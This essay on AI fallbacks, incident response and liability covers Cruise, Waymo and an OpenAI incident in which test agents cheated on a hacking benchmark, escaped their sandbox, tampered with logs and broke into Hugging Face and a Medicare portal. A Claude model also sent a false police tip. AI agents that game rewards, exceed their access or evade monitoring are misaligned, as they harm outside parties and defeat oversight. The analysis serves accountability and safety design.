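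Boeing changed the MCAS software before US regulators let the 737 MAX return to service in November 2020. MCAS now compares two sensors, both of which every 737 MAX already had, and stays off if they disagree by too much. It also acts only once each time the sensors show too steep an angle, and the pilots can always overpower it.

If two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Switching MCAS off is an acceptable response because pilots can fly the aircraft safely without it. If the aircraft had needed MCAS all the time, it would have needed a third sensor, so that a faulty one could be identified by comparison with the other two.

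### The robotaxi that pulled over

Cruise, then owned by General Motors, had given its cars a fallback for collisions. On the night of 2 October 2023, a driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the light. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her 20 feet (Fortune, 2024). She survived with severe injuries. The driver of the Nissan fled.

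Cruise had designed the pull-over to get a car out of traffic after an incident and into a minimal risk condition, where nobody would run into it. The software chose how to stop by estimating how serious the collision was, based partly on what the car had hit and which side had taken the impact. As a precaution, it treated any small or unidentified object as a possible person. But it wrongly concluded that something had hit the side of the car, so it chose to pull over.

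Exponent, an engineering consultancy that investigated the accident for Cruise, found other errors. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car didn't register that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, where it had little to gain by moving. One of its cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and didn't track her. It had identified her as a pedestrian 38 seconds before the collision.

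None of Cruise's five degraded states applied just before the accident, because they covered equipment failures and the car's equipment was working. The problem was that the software misjudged what was around and under the car, and remote staff in Arizona had no time to correct it. According to internal interview notes in the Cruise filing, one of them saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side".

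Cruise's engineers could have made a better choice without foreseeing an accident as unusual as a Nissan throwing somebody into the car's path. They only had to ask what might be under a car that has just hit something. Staying still may hold up traffic or get the car hit from behind, but moving may crush a person. A human driver can get out and look, and Fox Business reports that Exponent concluded a human would have done better. Engineers who remove the driver have to replace that check, for example with a rule that the car stays still until a camera or a remote operator has confirmed that nobody is underneath. In November 2023, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after a similar collision.

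Cruise was also slow to explain what had happened. More than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators and city officials the next day. Cruise planned to rely on the full video to inform them, but poor internet connections probably disrupted playback in three of the meetings, and nobody pointed out the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise, found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead the regulators, but blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. The regulators needed to know about the dragging because Cruise's other cars could have made the same manoeuvre that afternoon.

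California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

### Waiting for an answer in San Francisco

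On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights, and Waymo's cars caused trouble by staying still. A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for a reply. Waymo had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment", according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

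For the first few hours this worked, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At about 5 p.m., requests began to arrive much faster than usual, and replies took longer. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., and that they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96 per cent of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. Waymo adds that ordinary traffic caused some of the stops.

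The remaining stops could be serious. In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city says that a stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and that firefighters at the burning substation had to move another. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 cars that somebody had to retrieve by hand. The city admits that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, but it identified 42 incidents involving self-driving cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

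A moderate rise in requests can cause very long delays. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it had for each car, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose five operators each answer two requests a minute. Normally three requests arrive each minute, and no car waits long. If 15 arrive each minute, the operators can answer only ten, and the backlog grows by five. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait half an hour.

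Remote help is a sensible fallback when cars need help one at a time, but the power cut affected hundreds at once. It also disrupted mobile phone networks, as Axios reported, and cut power at some of Waymo's facilities. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Mexico Business News (*California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*), "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem".

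A company that expands its fleet has to review the fallbacks it chose for a smaller one. Waymo's confirmation checks were probably a good decision when it had few cars. Waymo says that they worked in smaller power cuts and that it is now adapting them to its present scale. It had reason to do so earlier. During an emergency in June 2025, city dispatchers called its hotline five times without getting an effective response, and the mayor had to text the company. Waymo didn't need to foresee the substation fire to ask how the hotline and remote staff would cope if many cars needed help at once.

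Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and can now mark an area as having no power so cars there need to ask less often. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires companies to respond to calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and to order their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of a request.

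In November 2026, Waymo paused its service in San Francisco after several of its cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The following week, it paused rides throughout the Bay Area before the next storm (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*). Stopping early costs the company fares, but it lets the cars return to their depots while the roads are still clear.

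### The case against more fallbacks

Cruise's pull-over and Waymo's confirmation checks were both safety features, and both contributed to harm. An engineer could reasonably conclude that every fallback is another thing that can go wrong. Each one costs money, needs testing, and can interfere with the rest of the system, as Volvo's emergency brakes might have done in Uber's test car.

False alarms are another drawback. Suppose the monitor in the earlier calculation wrongly flags 1 per cent of the tasks that the agent performs correctly. In a million tasks, it would catch 900 dangerous errors and raise 9,990 false alarms, so about 92 per cent of its alarms would be false. If a clerk needed two minutes to check each alarm, checking them all would take 363 hours. Clerks who find nothing wrong nine times out of ten will probably start approving payments without checking them.

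These drawbacks are a good reason to choose fallbacks carefully, and sometimes to leave one out. How readily a fallback should start depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. If the shop holds a correct refund until morning, a customer waits a few hours, so the shop can accept many such delays. A car that brakes hard for a plastic bag on a motorway may cause a crash, so its designers should require stronger evidence before it brakes. DeBardeleben, who writes about AI agents in scientific computing, admits that a system that blocks uncertain actions will sometimes be annoying, but often prefers this to damage that nobody notices.

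Builders also need to treat the fallback as a part of the system that can hurt people. Cruise could have tested its pull-over with a dummy under the car. Waymo could have rehearsed a night when hundreds of cars sent requests for help at the same time. Such tests cost much less than the accidents, and they would have addressed the engineer's objection by showing whether the fallback made matters worse.

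### Choosing to have no fallback

A system always does something when it fails, whether or not anybody planned it. The refund agent had no fallback for unknown codes, so it guessed. The people who released it may never have discussed what it should do with such codes, but by releasing it they accepted whatever it would do. Similarly, when Boeing connected MCAS to a single sensor, it determined what would happen if that sensor failed.

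Having no fallback can be the right decision. If a music app's recommendations fail, its users can pick their own songs, and a backup system might cost more than it is worth. Simpson and Müller's tolerance level can allow for that. But even when the omission happens to do no harm, a builder can explain it only after weighing the likely harm against the cost of a fallback.

This limits the excuse that Matthias offers to the makers of unpredictable machines. People can decide what a system should do after a failure without knowing why or when it will fail. If the software firm could not predict what its agent would do with an unknown code, it had more reason to build a lookup that would hold the payment.

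The software firm shares the decision with the model company and the shop. The model company can train its model to ask instead of guessing, and the shop can choose how long to keep customers waiting. Before approving the launch, the head of customer service could have asked what the agent would do with a product it didn't recognise.

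## Safeguards, warnings and duties once AI agents are running

Builders choose most fallbacks before a system starts work, but they keep learning about the system while it runs. When a warning arrives, someone has to decide whether to stop the system, and later whether to restart it. People at OpenAI made several such decisions in the summer of 2026.

### From the first warning to the last shutdown

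In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. They were trying to cheat on a test OpenAI had given them, ExploitGym, whose 898 tasks measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that the agents obtained login details, some internal data and four private collections of code.

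The agents were in internal use before release, so nobody had deployed them in the usual sense. Hugging Face still had to deal with a real break-in, even though it had not agreed to anything. Builders' duties to outsiders therefore have to start when a system can first affect them, which may be months before it goes on sale.

OpenAI's public products have safeguards that these agents lacked. Filters block dangerous requests, standing instructions set limits on what the model may do, and a second model can review risky actions before the agent takes them. OpenAI turned the filters off to measure the most its models could do, which makes sense because refusals would have interfered with measuring their hacking ability. But this doesn't justify leaving out a monitor that only watches and raises an alarm. OpenAI already used such monitors, which read a model's chain of thought (the text in which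 it reasons before acting), on many training runs and on most of its employees' coding agents, but not on these tests.

People at OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in. The table draws on the company's account and on the timeline in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* by Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026):

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
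|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was exchanging messages with others, and agents were reaching the internet without permission | The team that saw this didn't shut anything down |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents working on ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal service | Responders took the service offline and closed the weaknesses they had found |
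| 7 July | – | OpenAI resumed the cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Nothing, while the agents were breaking into Hugging Face | – |
| 19–20 July | An alert led investigators to the agents, and then to the break-in | OpenAI began stopping the tests and told Hugging Face |
| 23–29 July | One version of a model was still running on the 29th | OpenAI shut down the research models, then stopped training |

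The warnings didn't all reach the same people. OpenAI says that the leaders who dealt with the July alert did not know how much the agents' messages to one another mattered. OpenAI had all of this knowledge, which is often split between companies, and could have passed on the May observation in an email.

The decision of 7 July is the hardest to defend. The responders had treated the problem as an ordinary intrusion, in which you find the flaw, fix it and carry on. That works reasonably well when the intruder is an outsider who has been locked out, but OpenAI was about to switch these agents back on. By the next day, the agents had found another way to the internet, through a previously unknown flaw.

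Nobody at OpenAI could have named that flaw in advance, but agents that had just broken into one service were likely to try again. That risk was specific enough to suggest precautions, such as running the monitors or cutting the agents off from the service. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth, in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and former OpenAI contractor, told Booth that the environment was never truly sealed off, because the agents could use it to download software. OpenAI could answer that some tests need that software, but it would then have had to accept the gap and monitor it.

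Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did. On 16 July, it announced that an AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Three days later, OpenAI discovered that the agents were its own.

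### Misaligned agents or management decisions

OpenAI's explanation begins with four patterns in the agents' behaviour: cheating for a better score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting one another's goals. OpenAI calls this behaviour "misaligned", meaning that it departs from what the developer intended. The agents also exploited previously unknown flaws in supporting software. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls the combination "an outlier scenario". The company at first understood the incident mainly as a security problem and later came to see it as a case of misalignment, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*.

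Nguyen and colleagues think that words such as "rogue" and "misaligned" hide the choices of OpenAI's managers, who set the agents' goals and limits. Brinsa took a similar view of the PocketOS case. Nguyen and colleagues prefer the term "AI model hazards", by which they mean conventional safeguard failures for which a company can be held responsible. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating the incident. Nguyen and colleagues warn that investigators who start from the models' behaviour may end up helping OpenAI defend itself.

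The two explanations mostly answer different questions, so they can both be right. OpenAI explains why the agents attacked Hugging Face, and Nguyen and colleagues explain why nobody stopped them. OpenAI doesn't dispute the second explanation. It admits that it left safeguards off, had weaknesses in passing warnings on, and should have responded earlier to some early signals.

Even the misalignment has human causes. OpenAI found that during training, some agents had broken into parts of their environment to complete a task and had been rewarded for it. One agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to access the original, copied it and scored well. Nobody wanted this result, and OpenAI says it's difficult to find every faulty task when training on such a scale. But people at OpenAI chose the tasks and designed the rewards, so the model's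 misalignment is a result of their work.

Nguyen and colleagues overstate their case in places. They write that OpenAI ignored the first warning signs, but a team did notice them, and it isn't publicly known whom that team told or what it recommended. They also see no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. Their own timeline counts somewhat against this, since OpenAI found a version still running nine days after it identified the model responsible. The cause may have been poor housekeeping rather than a clever model, but outsiders would be at risk either way.

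Studying the behaviour also has a practical use. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, wants AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the "motives" behind the worst ones. If OpenAI learned only that it should have stopped the test on 27 June, it would stop the next one sooner but still have a model that breaks into things when it gets stuck. Retraining the model alone would leave the same on-call staff making the same decision about whatever the next model does.

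Most of the public evidence about the decisions comes from OpenAI. Forlini reports that the company asked METR and Redwood Research for an independent analysis, but only of the events from 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the warnings in May and June. Their report also didn't cover how well the safeguards worked. The official investigators can demand documents, so they may be able to establish who approved the restart and what that person knew.

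### What tests after the event can show

After the incident, OpenAI wrote a new test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. The company found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with safeguards it already had, the instructions and surrounding software of a public product. That product is ChatGPT according to OpenAI's blog post, but Codex, the company's coding agent, according to the technical report.

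The technical report calls these experiments "preliminary" and says the comparison was with the lighter, more generic instructions that OpenAI uses when it tests research models. A hundredfold fall is also less reassuring when there are many agents. METR and Redwood counted about 700 agents that took part in the attack. If the result carried over exactly, about seven would still have taken part, and one might have been enough to find a way in.

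OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which it has expanded since July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A day is plenty of time to stop a test. But for its reviews of past activity, OpenAI used hindsight to improve the monitoring so that it would catch the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. Monitoring improved this way will usually do better on the same incident, but it may still miss different behaviour in the next one.

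A fairer test would use the monitor that existed on 7 July. It would include other incidents that the monitor's designers hadn't studied and plenty of harmless activity, because a monitor that constantly raises false alarms would also have alerted the security team a day before the break-in. Even then, the results would show only that staff would have received an alert, not that they would have intervened. On 27 June, staff received an alert and traced it to the right agents, but let the test continue.

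Despite these limits, the results are relevant to blame, because tests after the event can provide evidence that a precaution would have helped. But they can't show what a careful person would have known beforehand, which depends on the warnings, the earlier escapes and the cost of running the monitors. This is awkward for OpenAI, because the better its safeguards perform in later tests, the harder it is to explain why it left them off.

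### Giving agents a way to stop

Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. Yet 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700. Some of the tasks may have no solution, as ExploitGym's creators suspected.

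OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up and that they used more questionable methods the longer they worked. It had let some of them reason for far longer than its public products allow. The figures don't fully separate the effect of working time from that of task difficulty, because agents also spend longest on the tasks they can't solve. But both effects suggest a fault in the setup, which gave agents a great deal of time, a task that might be impossible, and no acceptable way to report that they were stuck.

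The scoring of tasks in training can make this worse. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. An agent that can't solve the task honestly, but has a 30 per cent chance of getting a cheat past the automatic grader, can expect 0.3 if it cheats and 0 if it stops. Over many tasks, training will therefore strengthen cheating. Now suppose an honest report of failure scores 0.2 and a cheat that the grader catches scores −1. The expected score for cheating is then:

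0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

Stopping is now better, even for an agent with a 10 per cent chance of solving the task honestly, because it can expect only 0.1 for trying. A model rewarded too generously for stopping will abandon hard problems that it might have solved. OpenAI wants to reward agents for *correctly* identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification and stopping safely. It is easy to check whether an agent is right about a task that somebody broke on purpose, but much harder for the 198, because nobody knows which of them are impossible.

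Besides training an agent, builders can limit how long it may work, using software that the agent can't change. The limit would end hopeless attempts whatever the model had learned, but it would also end some promising ones, so a person might review the unfinished tasks and extend the limit for a few.

Some of OpenAI's agents read the messages about Hugging Face, judged the attack to be wrong and refused to join in, but hundreds of others carried on. Such a refusal would be far more useful if it also alerted a person, just as a held refund goes into a queue that somebody checks in the morning. An agent that stops also needs to leave its work in a state that others can deal with. If it gives up halfway through moving a company's records to a new database, it has to leave the old ones intact.

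### Watching, stopping and repairing

Once a system is running, the people behind it have four main duties: to watch what it does, make sure somebody can stop it, tell those it has affected, and repair or withdraw it. They have these duties even if nobody predicted what went wrong.

How closely builders should watch a system depends on what it could do unwatched. A music app may need little more than a way for users to complain, whereas agents trained to break into computers need constant attention. OpenAI now accepts the need for close oversight, and said in November 2026 that it was monitoring all internal uses in which models have access to tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

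The authority to stop a system has to belong to someone who is awake and who won't get into trouble for using it. For its most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the staff on call looked for a reason to stop the test and didn't find one that seemed good enough. Under the new rule, they would have needed a reason to let it continue. The rule will sometimes waste a day's work on a false alarm, but stopping a test harms nobody outside the company.

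Software can do a lot in thirty minutes, so OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page. Responders also need to be able to stop everything they are responsible for. An order to stop may not reach every copy, as shown by the version that was still running on 29 July, and OpenAI is developing tools to find and halt tests across the company. It also plans clearer rules on who may approve a restart. These matter just as much, because the agents broke into Hugging Face after a restart.

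Before restarting an AI system that has failed, builders should be able to explain why that kind of failure is now less likely, not just why the same failure can't happen again. If they can't, they should keep the system switched off or allow it to do less. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI repaired the service that its agents had attacked but left the agents unchanged. After the break-in, it locked away the research model, suspended some of its training and began retraining its models to stay within their tasks.

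### Telling the people affected

OpenAI found another break-in when it reviewed its earlier tests. According to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), one of the company's agents entered the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June and accessed both public and non-public files. The government learned of the break-in 84 days later, from an email that OpenAI sent to a public inbox on 10 September. The prime minister said it took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

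Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on the company's statement and press reports, reports that OpenAI didn't find the activity until mid-August, about eight weeks later. This was a failure of monitoring. OpenAI then waited nearly four more weeks to tell the government because it wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account. It has since said that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

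The company could have sent a short warning in August and the details in September. Wanting to be accurate is a reasonable motive for waiting, since an early report may turn out to be wrong. But a mistaken warning takes officials a few hours of checking their records, while without any warning they can't close the hole, check whether anyone else has used it, or warn other agencies.

Australian officials were slow too. They read the email on 11 September, told the country's cyber security agency four days later and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. A company that has broken into a government's computers should make sure its message reaches someone who can act on it, and a general inbox that staff check once a day is a poor choice. But the choice of inbox doesn't excuse the officials who had read the email and waited.

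Anthropic had a similar problem in a much less dramatic case. On 18 July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of those pages had a form for information about a killing, and the model filled it in. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

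This can be explained without a theory of misalignment, because the model did roughly what the task required, on a page where doing it was wrong. Whoever designed the task could have predicted that some randomly chosen pages would contain forms, and that real people would read what the model sent. A block on submitting forms would have prevented the harm without any improvement in the model's judgement. Anthropic also disclosed that a model had submitted forms to another government website instead of stopping before that step. Nguyen and colleagues' approach therefore works better here than for the Hugging Face break-in, which is partly explained by what the models had learned.

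The false tip seems to have done little damage, but the police couldn't have known in July that it came from a machine. If detectives had believed it, they might have questioned an innocent person or given a family false hope. The police said that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families" (Associated Press, republished by Fortune as *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). How fast a company has to tell people depends mainly on what they could still do with the information, and a detective with a new lead might act on it the same afternoon.

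Neither company was unusually careless by the standards of its industry. Axios reported that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during tests. These cases are public partly because OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed their records and announced what they found. A company that never looked would have avoided the bad publicity, which is a good argument against leaving disclosure voluntary.

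### Models that nobody can recall

All of this depends on the developer still controlling the system. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, can't recall downloaded copies the way Cruise recalled its cars.

The developer can still carry out some of the duties in a weaker form. It can't monitor other people's copies, but it can read reports of misuse and test the model further. It can publish a warning, though it has no list of users to send it to. It can release a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. It can also take the model off its own page, but it can't stop the thousands of copies that remain elsewhere.

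People also modify the copies. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that the security company ThreatDown found more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose publishers describe them as "guardrail-free", with 22 million downloads in 30 days. ThreatDown sells protection against such threats, and the number of users is probably much smaller than the number of downloads because one program can download the same model many times. Still, a developer who releases an open model today can foresee that somebody will remove its safeguards.

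Most of the developer's responsibility therefore concerns the decision to release. Before publishing a model, the developer has to ask what it could do if someone removed every safeguard. That is quick to answer for a small model that sorts recipes, but it's a serious question for a model that can do what OpenAI's agents did. OpenAI expects open models to reach that level soon.

Whoever runs a copy of a downloaded model takes on the duties to watch and stop the system. A shop that runs its refund agent this way benefits because it can switch the agent off without asking anyone, and no developer can suddenly change the model. But a shop is unlikely to have a security team on call. If it hires a software firm to set up the agent, they should agree in the contract who will watch it outside business hours.

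### When the law requires a report

OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face break-in within a day of linking the incident to its agents, but US law may not have required the company to report it to anyone. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which the three laws define identically. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the break-in may not meet that definition.

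The definition has four categories, and three of them require actual harm. The thresholds range from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. The fourth category requires no injury, but a model must meet every part of it:

- It used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.
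- The way it did so demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that the first two conditions were arguably met and that the third was the hardest. Evidence from August strengthens the case for deception, because METR and Redwood found that the agents had tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. However, OpenAI says the agents were trying to fool the automatic graders, and that it found little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers. Lawyers could dispute whether deceiving a company's grading software counts as deceiving the company. The third condition is still in doubt, since nobody was hurt and the damage was limited.

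Arnold and Llerena object that companies and regulators often can't tell whether these conditions apply without the information that a report is supposed to provide. They would require a brief report of any event that is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in a dangerous field or exposes a security failure, even if nobody was harmed. Longer reports could remain limited to more serious cases. They also want the laws to focus more on models that companies use only internally.

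With a lower threshold, officials might receive hundreds of trivial reports and overlook the important one, and a company might investigate less so that it has less to report. Arnold and Llerena would address this by setting minimum standards for risk assessments and letting companies report periodically and in aggregate where there is no urgency. New York's legislature had passed a stricter version. According to Booth, its sponsor, Alex Bores, says that it would have covered the break-in and that the governor signed a weaker version after lobbying by OpenAI and others.

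The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for models and for systems. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. They must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers for breaking it since August 2026.

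OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cautions that this doesn't prove the European rules work well, because the reporting duty has important limits. The Act mainly covers models that a company has put on the European market, and it's debatable how far it covers a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to monitor their products after sale and to report serious incidents under Article 73. According to the law firm Freshfields, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

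An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). Even after those dates, the kitchenware shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 73 wouldn't require anyone to report a night of wrong refunds.

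## How the law decides who pays

The 400 underpaid customers have a contract with the shop, so they can recover their money without proving that anybody was careless. People who have no contract with the companies involved are in a harder position. If a robotaxi hits a pedestrian, or one company's AI agents break into another company's computers, the victim usually has to sue in tort, the area of law that covers compensation for wrongs other than breach of contract.

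### Four routes to compensation

The routes vary from country to country, but most legal systems have some version of these four, and a victim can use several in one lawsuit:

| Route | What the victim must prove | The main difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care, took less than reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm | Showing what a careful company would have done |
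| Defective design | The product's design was not reasonably safe, and this caused the harm | Software may not count as a product |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | The activity is abnormally dangerous, and the harm came from that danger | AI is not an established example of such an activity |
| Liability for another's acts | An employee or other agent committed a wrong while doing the defendant's work | A program can't commit a wrong in the legal sense |

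Lawyers often call liability for defective products "strict" because a manufacturer may have to pay for a dangerous design even if its engineers were careful. But courts often weigh costs against risks when they judge a design, much as they would in a negligence case.

### The price of a precaution

CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025), a page about a California AI law, includes a legislative analysis that illustrates negligence with a hypothetical case. A company sells navigation software for self-driving cars. To save money, it doesn't properly test how the software responds to construction zones. A car using the software reaches an unmarked road closure, accelerates instead of stopping, and severely injures a pedestrian. The company owed the public a duty of care and breached it by failing to test the software properly. The breach caused the injury, and the harm was foreseeable because roads often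 close. The pedestrian can therefore claim damages for her medical costs, lost wages and pain.

In harder cases, the parties disagree about what reasonable care required. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss, leaving the precaution out is negligent when:

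B < P × L

Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so P here should be the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability.

Suppose a hosting company lets AI agents delete customers' databases with one command. It could require a person to confirm each deletion, at a cost of 200,000 dollars a year, including the customers' time. This would cut the yearly chance of a 50-million-dollar loss from 3 per cent to 2 per cent. The reduction is worth:

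0.01 × 50,000,000 = 500,000 dollars a year

The step would cost the company 200,000 dollars and avoid an expected loss of 500,000, so leaving it out looks careless. It would pay for itself even if it cut the chance of that loss by only 0.4 percentage points. If it wasted so much of the customers' time that it cost 600,000 dollars, leaving it out would look reasonable, but the company would then have to consider something cheaper, such as asking for confirmation only when an agent tries to delete a live database.

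The loss in the formula includes the losses of everyone affected, not just the company's. If the company's contracts cap its liability at one million dollars, the step saves the company only 10,000 dollars a year, and a company that considers only its own costs will skip it.

The numbers are also hard to estimate. A company with a 3 per cent chance of disaster each year has about a 74 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one, so a clean record is weak evidence that its risk is low. Courts seldom do the calculation and usually ask juries what a "reasonable person" would have done, but the formula still shows what the two sides should be arguing about.

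Even a victim who proves carelessness can lose on causation. In a hundred years without the confirmation step, the hosting company could expect three disasters, and the step would have prevented one of them. On these figures alone, the chance that it would have prevented any particular disaster is one in three, and civil courts generally require more than one in two. The victim needs better evidence, such as a log, usually held by the company, showing that the agent was deleting something no employee would have agreed to delete.

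Unpredictability is less of an obstacle, because tort law generally requires only that the kind of harm was foreseeable. Critics make a similar reply to Matthias. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) reports that many scholars still consider existing liability rules inadequate because AI models are opaque and unpredictable. He attributes this view to an assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive.

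### A fallback as the safer design

In many American courts, the victim of a defective design has to identify a reasonable alternative design that the manufacturer could have used to reduce the risk at an acceptable cost. California law is more favorable to victims, because once a victim shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

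A fallback is often the best alternative design for a victim to propose, because she only has to show that the system could have responded better after its mistake, not how to build a model that never makes mistakes. The woman the Cruise car dragged could argue that the car should have stayed still until somebody checked underneath it. Elaine Herzberg's family could have pointed to the Volvo's built-in emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off.

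The best evidence is a fallback that the company already used elsewhere. Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion on its website but not through its API, so it could hardly claim that a delay was impossible or too expensive. Improvements that a company makes after an accident are less useful, because victims in US federal courts can't use them to prove negligence or a defect. Otherwise, companies might be afraid to make them. But if Cruise had denied that its cars could stay still after a collision, a victim could have cited the software update in its recall to show that they could.

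The alternative design also has to be safer overall. Uber could reply that Volvo's radar might have interfered with its own, and Cruise could reply that a stationary car might get hit from behind. The court would then need evidence of how often each design causes harm, which gives companies another reason to test their fallbacks and keep the results.

American courts haven't settled whether software is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's claim against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead, partly on the basis that its app was a product, but the ruling was preliminary. Product liability also mostly covers injuries and property damage, not lost business. PocketOS would therefore probably have to rely on its contract with Railway, and such contracts usually favour the supplier.

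### When the employee is a program

Under vicarious liability, a shop must usually pay for the harm a dishonest clerk causes. The security expert Bruce Schneier wants the law to treat AI agents likewise, as agents of whoever deploys them. In *AI and Liability* (2026), he points out that a company that hires people to write summaries is liable for their mistakes. If the company could avoid this liability by using AI, it would have a reason to replace careful workers with software that makes more mistakes.

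An employer pays for wrongs committed by an employee, but a program has no legal duties to breach and so can't commit a wrong. A court could get around this by asking whether the same conduct would have been negligent in a human doing the same job. This would help the victim most when no person was careless. If a care robot kept pulling after a resident cried out, and a human carer would have been negligent to do the same, the care home would have to pay even if everyone had chosen and tested the robot well. The approach works less well for fraud and other wrongs that depend on intent.

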